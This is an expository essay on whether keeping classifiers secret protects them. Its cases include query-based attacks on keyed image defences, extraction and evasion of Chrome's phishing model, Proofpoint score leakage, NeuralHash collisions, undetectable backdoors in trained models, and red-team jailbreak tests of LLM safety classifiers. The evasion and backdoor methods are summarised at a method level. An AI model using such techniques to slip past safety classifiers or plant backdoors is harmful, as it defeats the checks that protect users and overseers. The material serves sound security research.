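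On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, their network classified 91.55% of unaltered images correctly, and 89.66% when an attacker without the key changed each brightness value by up to 3% of the full range. RobustBench's undefended network reaches 94.78% on unaltered images, so the key seems to lower accuracy by about three points, although the networks are not the same. RobustBench's leading model gets only 73.71% under attack, but its attacker knew everything about it, whereas the shuffled network's attacker lacked the key.

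An attacker who can submit queries doesn't need to know how the pixels are shuffled. He can treat the shuffle and the network together as one hidden classifier that takes an image and returns an answer. If he slightly brightens one pixel and the score for "dog" falls, he has learned the slope for that pixel, wherever the shuffle sends it. He can get the whole gradient for that image with about 3,072 queries, one for each brightness value in a CIFAR-10 photograph, and some attacks use far fewer by changing many pixels at once.

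AprilPyone and Kiya recognised this problem themselves in *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense Against Black-box Attacks* (2020), writing that key-based defences were not effective enough against attacks that need neither gradients nor the key. They proposed a vote among several networks, each with its own key and block size. This ensemble classified 95.56% of unaltered images correctly, and the attacks they tried succeeded less than 9% of the time. The result is encouraging, but an attacker can also query the ensemble, so an attack designed for it might succeed more often.

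The operator also has to train a new network each time he changes the secret shuffle, because a network trained on images shuffled one way won't recognise images shuffled another way. If the classifier takes a vote among several networks, he has to train several.

### A secret bit for every pixel

In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) use a key to detect altered images instead of classifying them. Their method multiplies each brightness value by a power of ten, drops the remaining decimals and replaces the result with a neighbouring prime number. A secret bit for each pixel determines whether that is the prime below or the prime above. For example, a brightness of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the rounded brightness is 0.37 or 0.41.

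The detector then finds the known images most similar to the new one, first in the network's internal representation and then among the rounded images. An attacker who makes the network classify a cat as a dog moves the cat image close to dog images in the internal representation. The rounded image moves much less, because small pixel changes stay small after rounding. The detector measures this mismatch in six ways, and a support vector machine uses the measurements to classify the image as altered or unaltered. Kaul and colleagues prove several bounds on the mismatch and report consistently strong results, including against adaptive attackers.

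For a CIFAR-10 photograph there are 2³⁰⁷² keys, but they differ very little in effect. If the method multiplies by 10,000, the largest gap between neighbouring primes is 36, so any two keys produce rounded values at most 0.0036 apart, which is less than the smallest brightness step in an ordinary digital image (1/255, or about 0.0039). An attacker who makes up his own secret bits will therefore get a rounded image that differs from the detector's by less than one brightness step at every pixel. If the method multiplies by 100 instead, the values can differ by as much as 0.08, but the rounding is then much coarser.

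The detector could still work well, because comparing the two representations may catch altered images whether or not the bits are secret. A tester could measure how much the key contributes by giving the bits to the attacker and seeing how far detection drops. The key is easier to change than a secret shuffle, because the operator can keep the network and only has to round the reference images again and refit the support vector machine.

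### Fresh randomness and averaging

All of these keys stay the same from one input to the next, which gives an attacker time to work them out. Pastrana Portillo suggests that Anagram could choose a new random mask for every packet. This would defeat his attack, which relies on recovering a fixed mask, but he did not test how it would affect detection. The operator does not have to remember fresh randomness or protect it after use, as he would a key. An attacker can't steal it, but he may be able to attack the classifier without it.

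Suppose the four-word filter now ignores one of its words, chosen at random for each message. The spammer knows this and considers two versions of his advertisement. In the first he disguises "prize" and adds "meeting". In the second he also disguises "free".

| Word ignored | Score of the first version | Score of the second version |
|---|---|---|
| prize | −1 (inbox) | −3 (inbox) |
| free | −3 (inbox) | −3 (inbox) |
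| invoice | −1 (inbox) | −3 (inbox) |
| meeting | 2 (junk) | 0 (inbox) |

The first version of the message gets through three times out of four. If the spammer sends it three times, the chance that every copy goes to junk is one in 64. The second version always gets through, but it needs one more misspelt word. The randomness makes evasion slightly harder, but it doesn't hide anything the spammer needs to know.

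Randomness also slows down an attacker who wants to copy the classifier, and averaging tells him by how much. Suppose the filter reports its scores but adds a random number with a standard deviation of 3 to each one. This is as large as the filter's largest weight, so a single answer is nearly worthless. The average of n answers has an error of only 3/√n. If the spammer sends 200 messages with the word "prize" and 200 without it, the difference between the two averages has a typical error of

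3 · √(2/200) = 0.3.

The attacker therefore learns that the weight of "prize" is 3, give or take 0.3. The noise raises the number of messages he needs from two to 400, and making the estimate ten times as precise would take a hundred times as many messages. The noise can be a useful obstacle if the operator also limits queries, but it makes the filter's answers less reliable for honest users, who see each answer only once.

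An operator can make simple repetition useless by computing the random number from the message and a secret key, so that the same message always gets the same answer. The spammer can then make a trivial change to each copy, such as adding a different word that the filter doesn't know, and average the answers as before.

An attacker with the parameters can do the averaging on his own computer. He draws many random numbers the same way the classifier does, computes the gradient for each draw and follows the average. Athalye and colleagues used this method, which they call expectation over transformation, in their 2018 re-test. They couldn't predict which random numbers the classifier would draw next, so they looked for changes that worked for nearly all of them. One defence resized each image at random and added a random border, and another randomly switched off some of the network's neurons.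 The attack reduced both to 0% accuracy.

This kind of attack does not weaken randomised smoothing, because the method averages over its own noise before making a prediction, and its guarantee applies to that prediction.

### Robustness from hard problems

Ciphers are secure because finding the key would take too much computation, even though a working key exists. Barreno and colleagues suggested that a classifier could be secure in the same way if finding the inputs it misclassifies took too long. Garg and colleagues (2020) later proved in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* that this is possible for at least some specially constructed tasks, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

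Their main tool is the digital signature. The owner of a private signing key can compute a signature for any piece of data, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Changing even one bit of the data makes the signature invalid, and nobody without the private key can feasibly compute a new one. In outline, the construction works like this:

1. An honest source signs each input and attaches the signature, with enough repetition that small errors in it can be repaired. If the source writes each bit of the signature five times, for example, a majority vote corrects any two wrong copies.
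2. The classifier repairs the signature and checks it against the input with the public key.
3. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives its ordinary answer. Otherwise it reports that somebody has tampered with the input.

An attacker who changes the input needs a new matching signature, which he could find with unlimited computing power but not with realistic resources. Knowing the classifier's algorithm, training data, parameters and public key doesn't help him. The design fully satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle because its only secret is a proper key. Garg and colleagues also proved that if no suitable computationally hard problems exist, no task can have a classifier that is robust only because attackers lack computing power.

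The secret belongs to the source of the inputs, not to the classifier. This suits a camera that signs its photographs so that nobody can alter them undetected on the way to the classifier. It doesn't help a spam filter, because the spammer writes the message and can sign it himself. The signature would show only that nobody has changed the message since he signed it. The construction shows that computational hardness can protect a classifier in principle, but no one has found a way to get the same protection for unsigned inputs that anyone can send.

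### A key that works for whoever trained the model

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) uses signatures for the opposite purpose. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved later by changing it slightly, without the bank noticing anything wrong.

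In the first construction, the company adds a signature check to the finished classifier. The check treats some inconspicuous details of the application as a possible signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the classifier reverses its output. Otherwise, the output is unchanged. The company has the signing key, so it can adjust those details to form a valid signature for any application, while anyone else would have to forge one.

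This key passes the tests that the others failed. There are far too many keys to try, and queries reveal nothing because someone without the key can't feasibly find any input on which the altered classifier and the original disagree. For the same reason, the change barely affects accuracy. Even someone who has seen several of the company's doctored applications can't make a new one, because the old signatures don't help him forge another. The bank could still discover the check by reading the classifier's code, since training wouldn't produce anything that looks like a signature check.

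The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the training data and all the parameters. It applies to certain simple classifiers that first compute a large number of random features and then learn a weight for each. The company follows the usual training procedure, except that it draws the random features from a slightly different distribution, which contains a secret pattern. Under a standard type of cryptographic assumption, that person cannot efficiently distinguish these features from properly random ones. The company can use the secret pattern to change the classifier's answer for an input by altering the input slightly.

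Huang and colleagues suggested in 2011 that an operator might keep the random numbers used in training secret. In this construction those numbers act as a key, but the trainer can use it against the operator. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that a backdoored classifier can be indistinguishable from a robust one even though every input can be changed slightly to fool it. Testing its robustness with an adaptive attack would reveal no weakness, because the tester lacks the key. The bank can rule out this particular construction by supplying the random numbers itself and checking that the company used them, but that takes much of the work of training the classifier in-house.

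## Deployed classifiers whose details became known

Few commercial classifiers have a key. Their operators instead keep some mixture of features, parameters and scores secret. Outsiders have sometimes discovered these details, as they did for a browser's phishing filter, a company's e-mail filter and an image-matching program on phones. The classifiers that now screen conversations with language models are newer, and their developers differ in how much they publish.

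### Google's phishing filter in Chrome

A phishing page imitates a trusted site, such as a bank's, to collect passwords. Google's Chrome browser checks every address against lists of known malicious sites, but a new phishing page is not yet on any list, so Chrome also runs a classifier on the page itself. The browser fetches an updated model when it starts and at intervals afterwards, according to *Safe Browsing*, a documentation page from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome.

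Google made most of the design public. Chromium's *client model.proto* (2011), a file in the browser's source code, gives the scoring formula. The model is a list of rules, each with a weight and one or more features. The browser multiplies each rule's weight by the values of its features, adds up the results, and converts the total to a probability of phishing, as in logistic regression.

Google kept secret which words and addresses the rules looked for. According to a comment in the file, it hashed the features to "make it harder for phishers to reverse engineer" the model.

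A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a number of fixed length, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the number. The browser hashes the words and addresses it finds on a page and looks for the results in the model, so it can apply a rule about a word without storing the word. But anyone can hash a guess and check whether the result is in the model, so hashing only hides text that is hard to guess. A phishing filter's features are words and addresses that occur on web pages, which are much easier to guess than a long random password.

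In *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (2016), Liang, Su and colleagues extracted the browser's model, which had 2,130 rules built from 1,009 features. They found 14 of the features in the program itself and guessed 801 of the other 995. With these they recovered 1,807 rules (84.8%) in full and 196 in part, leaving 127 completely hidden. They fully recovered 66 of the 100 rules that counted most heavily against a page, a somewhat lower share than for the rules overall.

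Liang and colleagues say in their introduction that the guessing took about a dozen hours. The separate runs add up to about 26 hours, but many features turned up in more than one run, and guessing with ordinary text in seven languages found two thirds of the hidden words and phrases in 8.8 hours. They do not say how long they spent locating the model in the browser, which surely took more skill than the guessing.

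They considered whether Google could have protected the features by choosing longer phrases. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10²⁰ possible five-word phrases, far too many to hash. But a phrase is useful to the filter only if it occurs on real pages, and a page of 1,000 words contains only 996 five-word phrases, so an attacker who collects suitable pages can skip nearly all of the 10²⁰. Google could also have mixed a secret number into every feature before hashing it, but the browser would have needed that number too, so anyone could have found it there.

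Liang and colleagues then tested whether the recovered rules could be used to evade the filter. They brought all 100 recent phishing pages in their test below the filter's threshold of 0.5, once by adding features typical of legitimate pages and once by removing suspicious ones. They never had to remove more than five features from a page. Adding six phrases to one imitation of a bank's login page lowered its score from 0.9986 to 0.2784. The total z fell from 6.57 to −0.95, an average of about 1.25 per phrase.

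The filter's position in the system made this worse. Chrome requested a check from Google's servers only if a page's score in the browser reached the threshold. The servers may have had a better classifier that attackers could not read, but it never examined pages that scored below the threshold.

Liang and colleagues report no reply from Google. Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues (2024) followed the filter's later development in *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing*. Until September 2020 the threshold was fixed in the program. Afterwards Google sent a threshold with each model, and the values they saw were about 0.9, then 0.2, then 0.5 again. Google also added a second classifier that classifies pages by their appearance. These changes gave attackers more to keep up with, but anyone with a copy of the browser still had everything needed to compute its verdict.

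In 2023, members of the group behind the 2016 attack returned to the filter in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (Miao, Feng and colleagues). They found that the old technique still worked on the original classifier, and they also took the new image classifier out of the browser. Google had hashed the names of the image classifier's 18 phishing categories, but the attack did not need them, and the researchers could guess from the classifier's answers that the categories were probably sites that phishers often imitate. They slightly altered 135 phishing pages that the image classifier had recognised, and all 135 then got past it. When 23 computer science students looked for the alterations, they correctly pointed them out in only 34% of attempts.

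Miao and colleagues also tested two remedies. After they retrained the classifier on 50 of the altered pages, it recognised the other 85. Without retraining, it recognised 92 of the 135 when they filtered fine detail out of the screenshots. Neither test used an adaptive attack, so these results are probably too favourable.

It is hard to tell how much the leak harmed Chrome's users, because the filter was weak even against phishers who had never studied it. Pourmohamad and colleagues put its detection rate at 14%. In May 2020 they set up 490 harmless imitation phishing sites and watched Google's blocklist for a week. On desktop computers, the list picked up 310 of the 315 sites they reported to Google directly, but only one of the 175 they left for the browser to detect. The researchers told Google about the problem in February 2021, and the Chrome team agreed with the findings and said it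 was working on better detection. By April 2023, the list caught 51% of unreported sites within a week, provided the sites were not designed to hide from Google's own visits.

Google has since given its servers a larger role in classifying pages. In 2025 it described a new layer of protection against fraudulent technical-support pages. A small language model in the browser reads a suspicious page and extracts details such as its apparent purpose, and the servers give the final verdict. Someone who copies the model from the browser therefore no longer has the whole classifier. But the browser still decides which pages look suspicious enough to examine, so part of the old weakness remains.

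### Proofpoint's e-mail filter

Proofpoint sells e-mail protection to organisations. Its filter wrote its classifier's scores into the headers of the messages it processed. Headers are technical lines that travel with an e-mail, and recipients can display them, so people could learn about the classifier without taking the software apart. NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of security flaws, says that an attacker could collect these scores, train a copy of the classifier on them, and use the copy to write malicious e-mails that get better scores.

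A score in a header helps an administrator see why the filter stopped a message, but it also helps someone training a substitute model, who can learn far more from scores than from labels alone. Proofpoint's headers also made the copying hard to notice, because people can read the headers of their own mail without leaving a trace at the vendor.

The public records don't include how long it took to make the copy. Positive Technologies' *PT-2020-10610 · Proofpoint · Proofpoint Email Protection* (2020) credits the discovery to Nick Landers and one other person, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2019-20634* links to the researchers' code and to their slides from DerbyCon, a security conference, in 2019. The flaw affected versions up to 8 September 2019. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, dates the official entry to 30 March 2020.

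INCIBE rates the flaw's severity at 3.7 out of 10 (low), or 4.3 (medium) on an older scale. The older rating is based on a partial loss of confidentiality and no other damage. That is accurate for the leak itself, since publishing a score doesn't stop a filter from working, but it leaves out the later harm if somebody uses the copy to plan an attack. A low rating is still defensible, because the attacker must also write an e-mail that gets past the real filter and deceives the person who opens it.

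Proofpoint responded with two security advisories. The cut-off date of 8 September 2019 suggests that it changed the product afterwards, but the date could also just mark when the researchers made their discovery public. Positive Technologies recommends additional filtering rules for older versions.

Unlike the Chrome leak, this one has a simple technical remedy. The vendor can leave the scores out of the headers, or encrypt them so that only the customer's administrators can read them. An encryption key would meet Kerckhoffs's requirements because the administrators could replace it without retraining the classifier. But closing the leak doesn't remove the copies people have already made.

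### Apple's NeuralHash

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photographs being uploaded to its iCloud storage service with a list of known images of child sexual abuse. The system used NeuralHash, a perceptual hash function, which gives pictures that look alike the same code or a similar one. An ordinary hash function would not work, because changing a single pixel changes the whole hash. NeuralHash uses a neural network to reduce each picture to a 96-bit code. It compares pictures instead of sorting them into classes, but the phone used it to make a yes-or-no decision, and it has the same weaknesses as a classifier.

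Apple described the system in detail but did not publish the network. However, the network's files had been on iPhones since at least iOS 14.3, released on 14 December 2020. No one drew public attention to them until eight months later, after Apple had announced the system and people knew what to look for. AppleInsider reported that a Reddit user called Asuhariet Ygvar believed he had found the right files because their names began with the same prefix as in Apple's documentation and the parts he could check behaved as Apple had described.

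He posted a working reconstruction on 17 August, less than two weeks after the announcement. More serious attacks quickly followed, according to a report quoted by OSnews. By the next day, Cory Cornelius, a researcher at Intel Labs, had produced a collision, meaning two different pictures with the same code.

Some collisions are unavoidable, because there are vastly more possible pictures than 96-bit codes, of which there are about 8 × 10²⁸. A perceptual hash function is also supposed to give the same code to two versions of one photograph. Collisions become a problem when the two pictures look nothing alike. If the codes were random, finding a second picture to match a given code would take about 8 × 10²⁸ tries. But a neural network's output changes smoothly with its input, so an attacker who has the network can follow the gradient towards that code, as he would to evade a classifier. In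 Cornelius's pair, one picture was a photograph of a dog and the other was an artificial image.

Collisions could lead to false accusations. Schneier (2021), in *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered*, expected that people would next create harmless-looking images whose NeuralHash codes match those of prohibited ones. An attacker could send these to a victim, but would first need the codes of real prohibited images, which Apple did not reveal, and would need more than 30 matching pictures to trigger an alert. Somebody could also cause the opposite error by altering a prohibited image so that its code no longer matches.

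Apple responded that the extracted version was not current and that Apple would not use it. It also said that it had planned for collisions. If the phone reported enough matches, Apple's servers would check the pictures with a second hash function, separate from NeuralHash, before any person looked at them. Apple did not publish the details of this second function.

The second check was a reasonable precaution against false accusations. Roboflow, a company that makes computer vision tools, ran the colliding pictures through CLIP, a neural network from OpenAI, and CLIP easily told them apart. Roboflow argued that a picture that fools two networks at once would be much harder to make. That is probably right, but the experiment is weak evidence for it, because the artificial picture was made to fool only NeuralHash. An adaptive attacker would optimise a picture against several networks together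 and hope that it also fooled Apple's second check.

An attacker would have had little to guide him against the second function, though, because Apple planned to keep it on its own servers and had no reason to show its output to the sender of a picture. Its details were therefore much better protected than those of NeuralHash, which was on every iPhone. But Apple could not have replaced the function quickly, as it could a key, and nobody outside the company could check whether it worked. If it had leaked, innocent users would have had to rely on the 30-match threshold and the human reviewers.

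The second check also could not catch altered images that no longer matched, because the servers would have checked only pictures that NeuralHash had flagged. Google's servers likewise checked only pages that Chrome had flagged. In both systems, the part that attackers could study determined which inputs reached the hidden part.

Schneier thought the plan was a bad idea and complained that Apple had considered only the cryptography, not how an adversary would treat the system as a whole. The cryptography used keys to hide the list of prohibited codes from users, and to hide users' photographs from Apple until there were enough matches. But it could only protect whatever output it received from the neural network, which had no key.

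Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it at the end of 2022, so nobody found out how well the second check would have worked. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, write that governments are considering similar checks for encrypted messaging services, even though the specifications of many widely used perceptual hash functions remain proprietary. Their results suggest that this secrecy gives limited protection, since they found collisions in both NeuralHash and Microsoft's equivalent, PhotoDNA, while treating each as a black box.

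### Classifiers that screen language models

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often bypass these refusals with a jailbreak. Many developers therefore add separate classifiers. An input classifier checks the user's messages, an output classifier checks the model's replies, and either can stop the exchange. An attacker must then get past both the model and the classifiers with the same conversation.

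Some developers publish the weights of such classifiers. Meta has done so with Llama Guard since 2023, Google with ShieldGemma since 2024 and OpenAI with gpt-oss-safeguard since 2025. These companies intend the models mainly for other people's products. A small company that can't afford to train a classifier can download one, test it on its own data and adapt it. An attacker can download it too, which gives him white-box access and lets him try unlimited inputs on his own computer, where no operator will see them.

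A company that uses a published classifier can still keep some details secret. It can train the classifier further on private examples, which leaves an attacker with grey-box rather than white-box access, although attacks prepared on the public version may well transfer. With gpt-oss-safeguard, it can also write its own policy, which the model takes as ordinary text input along with each message. The company could rewrite the policy every day without retraining the model, so the policy is the easiest secret to replace in any of these systems. However, the policy is not random, since one for a children's forum has to forbid roughly what anyone would expect, however it is worded.

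Other classifiers stay on the developer's servers. OpenAI publishes a classifier for others to use but keeps the ones that guard its own services closed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps its classifiers closed but has written about them at length, beginning with *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

Anthropic explains in the paper how it built them. Its staff wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of what users may and may not ask about, with an emphasis on chemical, biological and similar weapons. A language model then generated many example requests and replies for each item, and Anthropic trained an input classifier and an output classifier on these. The output classifier checks the reply as the model produces it and can stop it partway. When a new kind of misuse appears, Anthropic can add to the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

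Anthropic published the method, the tests and the drawbacks. It also published the instructions for the language model that graded the testers' results. The grader compared each reply with a list of key topics and accepted it only if it covered a minimum number of them, so testers got no credit for simply avoiding a refusal. Anthropic did not release the classifiers' weights or training data. In the terms used for earlier experiments, a reader of the paper knows the learning algorithm and roughly what the classifiers look for, but not the parameters.

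The first test, held before the paper came out, was an invitation-only competition to make a guarded model answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all of them. In an estimated 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody found one that drew out as much detail as an unguarded model would give. The prototype withstood the attempts partly because it was too strict, and it also refused many harmless requests. Anthropic then trained a more practical version, which reduced the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. It refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased the computation needed to run the model by about 24%.

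Anthropic opened this version to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight levels of forbidden questions. By its count, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Four people got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The public test began a few days after the paper appeared, so its participants could read how the defence worked, as the 2019 guidelines of Carlini and colleagues require. Participants in the invited test could not. The classifiers, the questions and the number of participants also differed between the tests, so the difference in results can't be attributed to publishing the design. Neither test gave participants the parameters, so the results measure how well the classifiers work while the parameters stay secret, not how much damage a leak could do.

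*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor system with three changes. The output classifier now examines the whole exchange instead of the reply alone, because a reply can be harmless by itself and dangerous as an answer to a particular question. A classifier that needs little computation screens all the traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. The system also uses probes, which are small linear classifiers applied to the numbers the language model computes internally as it runs. Together, these changes reduced the computation needed to about one-fortieth of that used by a single classifier that reads every exchange, and the system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues report strong protection against universal jailbreaks after more than 1,700 hours of testing.

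A probe is harder to substitute than a text classifier. An outsider can train a text classifier on similar examples, but a probe's input is the internal state of a model that only the developer has. The secret is the whole language model, and its size makes it difficult to copy and expensive to replace. If someone stole the model, the developer could train new probes cheaply, but the thief could train similar ones.

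Outsiders as well as Anthropic's own staff tested the system. Testers recruited through HackerOne, a company that organises security testing, attacked it, as did the UK and US government institutes for AI security and the research organisation FAR.AI, each of which tried various versions. This approach falls between publication and secrecy, because outside experts can look for weaknesses but the public has to rely on the developer's account of much of what they found.

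As of October 2026, anyone can still download the classifiers of Meta, Google and OpenAI mentioned above, while those that guard the large commercial models remain on their developers' servers. The detailed public figures for Anthropic's system date from January 2026. They may no longer describe the system in use, because developers update their classifiers and release new models several times a year. People outside the company cannot check this, which is a drawback of closed classifiers even when the developer publishes as much as Anthropic has.

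### Three routes to a classifier's details

The cases involve three routes, which differ in what the attacker gets and in what the operator can do about it.

| Route | What an outsider gets | What the operator can see | What the operator can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software in users' hands (Chrome, NeuralHash) | The parameters, and unlimited private testing | Nothing | Can move the final decision to a server |
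| Informative outputs (Proofpoint) | Scored examples for training a copy | Little, if the examples come from normal use | Can remove, round or encrypt the scores |
| Repeated access (language models) | One verdict for each attempt | Every attempt | Can limit attempts, close accounts and retrain |

An attacker who relies on repeated access has to experiment on the operator's servers, which may be the main advantage of keeping a classifier there. Even if the attacker eventually succeeds, the operator has a record of the failed attempts and can use them as training data. Google and Apple could not have had such a record of the people who reverse-engineered their models at home.

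However, operators sometimes have good reasons to give a classifier to the people it is supposed to check, even if that isn't the safest option. Chrome examines pages in the browser partly because some phishing sites show Google's servers a harmless page and show the real one only to victims. Apple put NeuralHash on the phone so that it would not have to scan everyone's photographs on its servers.

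## What secrecy gains and what it costs the defender

Outsiders can copy, guess or do without each secret part of a classifier, but doing so takes effort. That effort may help the defender even if the secret is too weak to serve as a key. Secrecy also has drawbacks for both the defender and the people subject to the classifier's decisions.

### What an attacker has to spend

Even critics of secrecy accept that it adds work for an attacker. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) defend openness in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, but they say it is technically correct that hiding a system can protect it. If a designer takes every known precaution and then keeps the design private, an attacker has to work out the design before looking for mistakes in it.

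The value of the delay depends on how long an attack stays useful. A spammer needs 2,020 queries to copy a label-only filter with 100 features. At 100 test messages a day per account, that takes 21 days with one account or one day with 21 accounts. If the provider could make the copy useless every 30 days, the spammer would have nine days to use it with one account, or 29 days with 21 accounts.

Ordinary retraining seldom makes a copy of a filter useless. The earlier filter with two features scored a message as 2x₁ − x₂ − 2, where x₁ counted sales words and x₂ office words. An advertisement with five sales words and eight office words scored 0 and reached the inbox. Suppose the provider retrains on fresh mail and the formula becomes 2.2x₁ − 0.9x₂ − 2. The same advertisement now scores 1.8 and goes to junk. The spammer adds office words one at a time, and the second brings the score back to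 0. He gets past the retrained filter with two test messages instead of spending another three weeks.

To restore the whole delay, the provider would have to change what the filter relies on. If the filter ignored office words and instead checked whether the recipient had ever written to the sender, adding office words would achieve nothing, and the old copy would contain no information about the new feature. But thinking of such a feature and testing it is much more work than choosing a new key.

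Secrecy also exposes attackers who have to probe. Suppose the provider's monitoring has a 1 in 1,000 chance of noticing any one suspicious message. A spammer who knows the weights sends only his finished advertisement, so his risk is 0.1%. If he has to send 2,020 test messages first, and the chances are independent, the risk that the provider notices at least one is

1 − 0.999²⁰²⁰ ≈ 87%.

If an attacker has to test his messages on the provider's filter, the provider can close his account and train the filter on those messages. This benefit disappears if the attacker can run the classifier on his own computer, and it shrinks if he does most of his testing on a substitute model.

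Secrecy probably deters people without much skill or patience too, though none of the experiments described so far measured how many gave up. This protection can end suddenly, because once a skilled attacker publishes a working program, others only have to run it. That happened with NeuralHash, where a collision appeared within a day of the first public reconstruction.

### When people adapt to a rule they cannot see

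Loan applicants, like spammers, change their behaviour to get a better answer from a classifier, but many of the applicants deserve the loan. Research on strategic classification looks for rules that stay accurate when people adapt to them, and most of it assumes that people know the rule. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when a bank designs such a rule and then keeps it secret.

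Suppose a bank wants to lend to everyone whose true credit score is at least 600. Applicants can raise their scores by up to 50 points, for example by opening extra credit cards, without becoming more likely to repay. If the bank announced a cutoff of 600, people with true scores as low as 550 would get loans. It therefore announces a cutoff of 650. Everyone with a true score between 600 and 650 then raises their score enough to qualify, and nobody below 600 can, so the bank lends to exactly the people it wanted to.

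If the bank keeps the bar of 650 secret, the applicants have to guess.

| Where applicants think the bar is | Who raises their score | Qualified applicants refused |
|---|---|---|
| 650 (correct) | 600 to 650 | None |
| 640 | 590 to 640 | 600 to 650 |
| 660 | 610 to 660 | 600 to 610 |

If applicants guess that the cutoff is 640 when it is 650, those who raise their scores stop ten points short, and those between 640 and 650 do nothing because they think they already qualify. The bank loses all the qualified applicants in a 50-point band because of a ten-point error. Guessing ten points too high does less damage, because only people between 600 and 610 wrongly conclude that they can't reach the cutoff.

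Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as

err(f, f̂) − err(f, f),

where f is the bank's rule and f̂ is what applicants believe it to be. The first term is the share of applicants whom the bank misjudges when they adapt to f̂, and the second is the share when they adapt to the real rule. If 10% of applicants have true scores between 600 and 650, and everyone thinks the bar is 640, the price is 10 percentage points.

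The price is not always positive. Let E be the set of people who would get a loan if they knew the rule but don't get one when they have to guess. Nobody gains a loan by guessing, because an applicant who knows the rule already meets it whenever the effort is worthwhile. Secrecy corrects a mistake about someone in E only if the published rule would have approved that person wrongly, and such people can make up at most err(f, f) of all applicants. Everyone else in E is a new mistake. The price is therefore at least

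Pr[E] − 2 · err(f, f),

so hiding the rule hurts the bank whenever E contains more than twice the share of people whom the published rule misjudges. For example, if E contains 10% of applicants and the published rule misjudges 4%, secrecy costs at least two percentage points.

Secrecy can help a bank whose rule is too lenient. With a published bar of 610, applicants with true scores from 560 to 600 would get loans they shouldn't. If everyone thought the bar was 600, the bank would refuse all of them, but it would also refuse the qualified people between 600 and 610. That may be an improvement, but publishing a bar of 650 would be better still.

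Ghalme and colleagues tested the effect of secrecy on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a website where people lend to each other. They used six features that applicants could change, such as the amount requested and the number of credit enquiries. Each simulated applicant saw a sample of other people's requests and the resulting decisions, trained a classifier on them, and adjusted their own request accordingly. Keeping the lender's classifier secret, rather than publishing it, raised its error rate by about 9 percentage points when the samples were small. The increase was still about 4 points when each applicant had seen 4,096 decisions, far more than a real borrower could collect from friends.

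The extra error from secrecy persists because people with a good estimate of the rule can still fall just short of its threshold. In a simpler simulation with a single feature, the extra error levelled off at about 30 points even though applicants' estimates were almost exact. Secrecy also affects people unequally. In the loan experiment, about half of the qualified applicants who would have succeeded under a published rule failed when they had seen only a few decisions. One simulated applicant would have got the loan by changing nothing, but nearly all her contacts had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, changed her request and was refused.

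These results don't show that every bank should publish its rule. Prosper's own risk ratings stood in for creditworthiness, and real applicants may not respond as the simulated ones did. The definition also compares a published rule with the same rule kept secret, but a bank that chose secrecy could pick a different rule. A hidden bar of 600 would work perfectly if nobody tried to raise their score. Ghalme and colleagues show that a bank can learn a good hidden rule if it knows how applicants will guess, but they consider that knowledge unrealistic.

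People sometimes try to work out secret algorithms. In Germany, volunteers donated their credit records to a project that set out to reconstruct the scoring formula of SCHUFA, the country's credit-scoring company.

Secrecy may be the better choice for a spam filter, because most of the people who would adapt to a published rule are spammers. But some are charities and shops whose newsletters keep landing in junk folders. They would change their wording if they knew what was wrong with it, but they have to guess when the rule is secret.

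### The dispute over gaming

Public authorities and companies often refuse to explain their classifiers because they say people would "game the system". In *The Algorithm Game*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) define gaming as changing one's behaviour to affect an algorithm's estimate without changing the characteristic the estimate is meant to measure. By this definition, opening extra credit cards to raise a credit score is gaming, but paying off a debt is not, because it makes the borrower safer to lend to.

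*Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) collects examples of the argument for secrecy. The US tax service uses a formula to decide which returns to audit, and keeps both the formula and each return's score secret. Defenders of this secrecy argue that if people knew who was likely to be audited, those who weren't could cheat more safely, and judges have accepted similar reasoning. Credit bureaus and insurers also say that their formulas would become less accurate if customers could read them.

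The law professors Cofone and Strandburg think this threat is real but much narrower than people's frequent appeals to it suggest. Classifiers rely on proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what the decision maker wants to know. Whether disclosure leads to harmful gaming depends on how closely the proxy tracks the real criterion, how easily people can change the proxy, and whether those changes lead to wrong decisions.

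By this test, spam filters have one of the best cases for secrecy. The word "prize" is only loosely connected with fraud, and a spammer can disguise it in a second and get a message that is still fraudulent into the inbox. The case is weaker for a lender that looks for a long record of repaying loans on time. That record is close to what the lender wants to know, it takes years to build, and someone who builds one to get a loan has become a better borrower.

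Even a proxy closely connected to what it predicts can fail once people know it is being used. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of a meeting place that reveals who belongs to a drug gang. It may be a very accurate proxy, but it becomes useless once the gang learns that the police are watching, because the gang can meet somewhere else. Many of the regularities a malware detector learns are probably like this.

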